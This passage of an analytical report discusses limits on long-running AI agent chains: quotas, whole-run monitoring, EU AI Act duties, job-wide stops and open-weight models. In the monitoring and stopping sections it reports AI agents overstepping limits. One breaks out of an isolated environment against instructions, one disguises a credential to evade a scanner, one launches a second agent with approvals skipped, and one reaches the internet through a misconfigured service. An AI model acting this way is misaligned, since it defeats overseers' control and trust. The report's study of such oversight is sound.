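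MONA agents also give up good strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance. Partly for that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems. Developers have since been extending the horizon in training, as Liu and colleagues did with KLong. A cap on customers' episodes would not reverse this. If a developer trained a model on 12-hour attempts and then limited customers to one hour, the model would bring whatever it had learned from the long attempts into every one-hour episode.

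## Limits that follow the account, the operator or the task

A limit can constrain a project like Carlini's compiler only if it carries over from one session to the next. Account quotas, monitoring across episodes, legal duties and the power to halt a whole job can all carry over, but they cover different things and different people can enforce them.

| Limit | What it counts or covers | Who can enforce it | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
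|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account quota | All the tokens or money an account uses in a week or month | The model developer | Harm that takes little work, and use of other accounts or developers | Heavy users wait or pay more |
| Monitoring across episodes | What an agent or account does over time | Whoever can link the episodes | Steps it can't link or doesn't recognise as a warning | Less privacy, false alarms, extra computation |
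| Legal duties | The role someone plays and what the system is for | A regulator | People it can't find, and uses the law doesn't list | Paperwork and legal advice |
| Power to halt a job | Every model call that belongs to the job | Whoever runs the model | Harm done before someone decides to stop | Delayed work after a false alarm |

### Quotas on accounts

To enforce a quota on an account, a developer only has to count tokens. Anthropic has tried or announced several versions.

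In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max subscriptions, which cost between $20 and $200 a month. Some customers were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", according to the notice that Willison (2025) reproduces. One customer on a $200 plan had used model time worth tens of thousands of dollars. Anthropic expected the limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers. It also suspected some people of sharing or reselling accounts, as Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code* reports. Max customers who reached a limit could buy more usage at API prices.

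These limits applied across episodes, so a customer who restarted Claude Code a thousand times in a week still drew on one allowance. They also affected only about 5% of subscribers, fewer than a per-episode cap tight enough to slow a chain of episodes would have affected.

Outside scaffolds then put more strain on the subscriptions. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, in November 2025. It gives a model lasting memory and tools, and lets users message it through apps such as WhatsApp. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the number of running copies at more than 135,000, and the cost of running one for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000 in API prices. That cost looks extreme, since each of the 16 compiler agents cost only about $90 a day. Even at $90 a day, an agent would use more than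 the price of a $200 monthly plan within three days.

On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw, and said it would extend the rule to all outside scaffolds. Subscribers could still use OpenClaw if they paid for extra usage or supplied an API key. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had to manage its capacity and was prioritizing users of its own products and API. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) adds a technical reason. Anthropic's own tools arrange their requests so that the company can reuse text it has already processed, but outside scaffolds often did not. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open-source software. Competition may have played a part, but the cost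 of serving outside scaffolds would be enough to explain the decision.

In May Anthropic announced that from 15 June, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. The credit would pay for model calls at API prices and expire at the end of the month. Once it ran out, automated work would stop unless the subscriber had agreed to pay for more.

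The new rule covered OpenClaw, and also Claude Code whenever a script started it. It replaced a test of who had written the scaffold with a test of whether a person was at the keyboard, which is much more closely related to how long a chain can run. Carlini's loop would have needed the credit even though it used Anthropic's own product. At about $10 a session, the largest credit would have paid each month for about 20 of the loop's nearly 2,000 sessions.

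The credit never took effect, because Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), scripted use and outside apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits, which suggests that the April ban had also lapsed. Since October, the company's Max, Ultra and Team plans have included monthly API credits that customers can spend on unattended agents.

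Anthropic's stated reasons were cost and capacity, and people could always keep an agent running by paying API prices. The sequence shows that a developer can single out customers who use scaffolds and change what they pay, but not that doing so made anyone safer. Some of the work may have moved elsewhere, since OpenClaw also runs on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that OpenAI was meanwhile offering new business customers two months of free Codex use.

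A quota meant for safety would have to refuse customers willing to pay. Suppose each account could use $1,000 of model calls a week. One account would need 20 weeks to write a compiler that takes $20,000 of calls, but a company with ten accounts would need only two. To enforce the limit, the developer would have to check who was behind each account. It would also have to make exceptions for large legitimate customers, because a hospital that summarises every patient's records might use as many tokens as the compiler project did.

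### Monitoring whole runs

Operators can monitor what an agent uses its tokens for. OpenAI extended its monitoring to whole runs after trouble with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that staff gave the model a public contest in training small language models and told it to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions told participants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment so that it could do so. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

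A filter that checks each action separately can miss such behaviour, because every step may look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole run so far. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue.

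OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI gave no detection rate, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so the test is only a rough guide to how well the monitor works. In one missed action that is relevant to chains, the model had started a second coding agent from within its own session, using a setting that skips the usual approvals, although the job didn't require it.

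A simple calculation shows why it helps to look across episodes as well. Suppose that one job in 10,000 is going wrong, and that some odd action, such as opening a file unrelated to the task, is twice as likely in an episode of a bad job as in an episode of a good one. Seeing the action once raises the chance that the job is bad to only about one in 5,000. If it appears in 14 episodes in a row, the odds double 14 times and the chance rises to about 62%. (This assumes that each appearance is independent evidence. In practice a good job might need that file every time.)

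A developer that can't link episodes, as is often the case on the API, can judge each one only by its own weak signs. After a model's release, OpenAI also investigates by account. AI agents and human reviewers look for customers who misuse its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, for attempts to copy the models, and for misbehaviour by the models themselves. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the advantage is that investigators can combine information from several accounts. But they may find the problem only after harm has begun. People can also spread a harmful project over many requests that each look harmless.

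Developers could ask customers to label each request with an identifier for the job it belongs to. Honest operators might agree, especially if labels led to fewer false alarms. An operator who wanted to hide a chain could use a new label for every episode, so the labels would mostly help to catch chains that exceed a limit by accident.

Monitoring also takes a good deal of computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough AI investigators, which can alert people. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, that figure concerns internal research, and OpenAI won't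 pass the cost on to customers. If a developer had charged customers 20% more for monitoring, the compiler project would have cost $24,000, about what it would have cost under a cap half as long.

The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. A monitor that processes whole runs has access to a company's code, letters and plans, and linking episodes over weeks requires keeping those records for longer. After a false alarm, human reviewers read them too. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are misusing a model, and a monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Reviewers would have to examine about 1,090 accounts, about 1,000 of which would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

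### Legal duties on builders and operators

A developer's quotas and monitoring cover only the activity it can see. A law can place duties directly on scaffold builders and operators, whichever model they use.

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text, contains the definitions. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name, or puts the system into service under that name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. (The Act also uses "operator", but for providers, deployers, importers and distributors alike, which is much broader than the person who sets an agent to work.)

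| Role in the Act | Who this is in a chain | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, plus risk management for models with "systemic risk" | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of an AI system | Often the scaffold builder | Transparency if the agent deals with people or generates content, plus safety requirements if the system is high-risk | Transparency since 2 August 2026, high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
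| Deployer | The person or company that uses the agent at work | For high-risk systems, cooperation with authorities and, in many cases, telling people that the system helps to make decisions about them | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The later dates come from the July 2026 amendment. National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the rules start on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not delay the main duties on model developers. Gupta points out in *The EU AI Act for the Downstream Provider* that these duties had applied for a year before the European Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

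The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing rules for AI systems and models cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations or if the Commission designates it. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools in designating it. Autonomy can therefore bring extra duties for the model's developer, even if someone else builds the scaffold.

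A scaffold builder who offers an agent under its own name may well be the provider of an AI system. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the agent software industry foundation AAIF, applies the definition of a provider to companies that add instructions, memory and tools to another company's model. It also points out that the model developer's compliance work does not cover the finished agent. The scaffold builder is unlikely to count as a provider of the model too. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the Commission gives that role only to some of those who modify a model, and a scaffold doesn't change the model.

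A builder can be a provider without selling anything. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company whose engineer writes a loop for internal work may be both provider and deployer. But someone who runs OpenClaw at home to sort private email has no duties as a deployer. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and this exemption might cover a project like the Salesforce campaign. Free and open-source systems are exempt too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

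Even a builder who is clearly a provider has few duties if the agent's use isn't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants and grading students, but not writing a compiler, however long the work takes. One duty does involve run length, though it sets no maximum. Before first using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some companies must complete an assessment that describes how often and over what period they intend to use them, and send the results to the authorities.

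Sorting systems by their purpose works less well for agents that can do almost anything. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, notes that an agent's intended purpose can be hard to establish, and that a third party who changes a system can make it high-risk. An operator might do this just by telling a general office agent to rank job applicants. If the operator sets only a standing goal, such as keeping the office running smoothly, the model itself might choose the task that makes the system high-risk.

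California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is narrower, because it puts its safety duties on companies that develop the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses severe risks under both the Californian and the European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight. The Californian law could therefore affect how a developer tests a model before release, but it puts no comparable duties on people or businesses that only write or use scaffolds.

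### Stopping a whole job

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can stop an entire job at once. It connects to every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. Once someone decides to intervene, it halts the job's output within 35 seconds. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the model, as 日本時事新聞 reports, so it works even if the researcher's scaffold has no way to stop the job. The delay occurs because this infrastructure checks whether a job may continue and briefly stores the answer. If the central system breaks down, output also stops.

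Having the servers refuse every call that belongs to a job is much more effective against a chain of episodes than ending one episode. A script like Carlini's can keep opening sessions, but none of them can do any work. The project's files survive, so people can resume a job they stopped by mistake.

But deciding to stop an agent can take far longer than stopping it. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A month earlier, it had set a rule that, for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

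Delays matter more when many agents work together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A group that size does about 97 hours of agent work in 35 seconds, and 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours.

Control Room works because OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of these jobs, so it can tell which calls belong to a job and can end that job without anyone's permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats release to outside customers as a separate stage, in which the company relies more on the model's behaviour, on filters and on later investigation.

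A developer can still block a customer's account, but that may stop far more than the job that went wrong. A bank could lose its customer service because of one runaway agent in its accounts department. A determined operator can also take the project's files to another developer's model and continue. The operator can stop a single job without stopping the others by switching off its loop, if somebody is paying attention when it goes wrong.

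### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't enforce any limit on a model that runs on somebody else's machines. With an *open-weight* model, the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can download, run and build on it, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains. The developer doesn't see the calls, so it can't count, monitor or refuse them.

Open models are close behind the best closed ones. In early December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, put the gap at about three months. On a broader index of ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January, similar in size to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers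 can train on the questions. By these estimates, a strict limit on the best closed models would delay unrestricted use of similar abilities by three to ten months.

Scaffold builders need to change little to use open models, since programs such as OpenClaw already support them. The work need not be expensive either. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A quota generous enough for ordinary business customers would probably have allowed the same work on a closed model.

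Some limits still apply to open-weight models. The models need powerful hardware, and many people use them through hosting companies, which could apply quotas and monitoring as developers do. The AI Act's duties on system providers and deployers also depend on a system's purpose, not on whose model it contains. But when a company runs a downloaded model in its own loop on its own machines, usually nobody outside the company can stop the job or even knows it is running.
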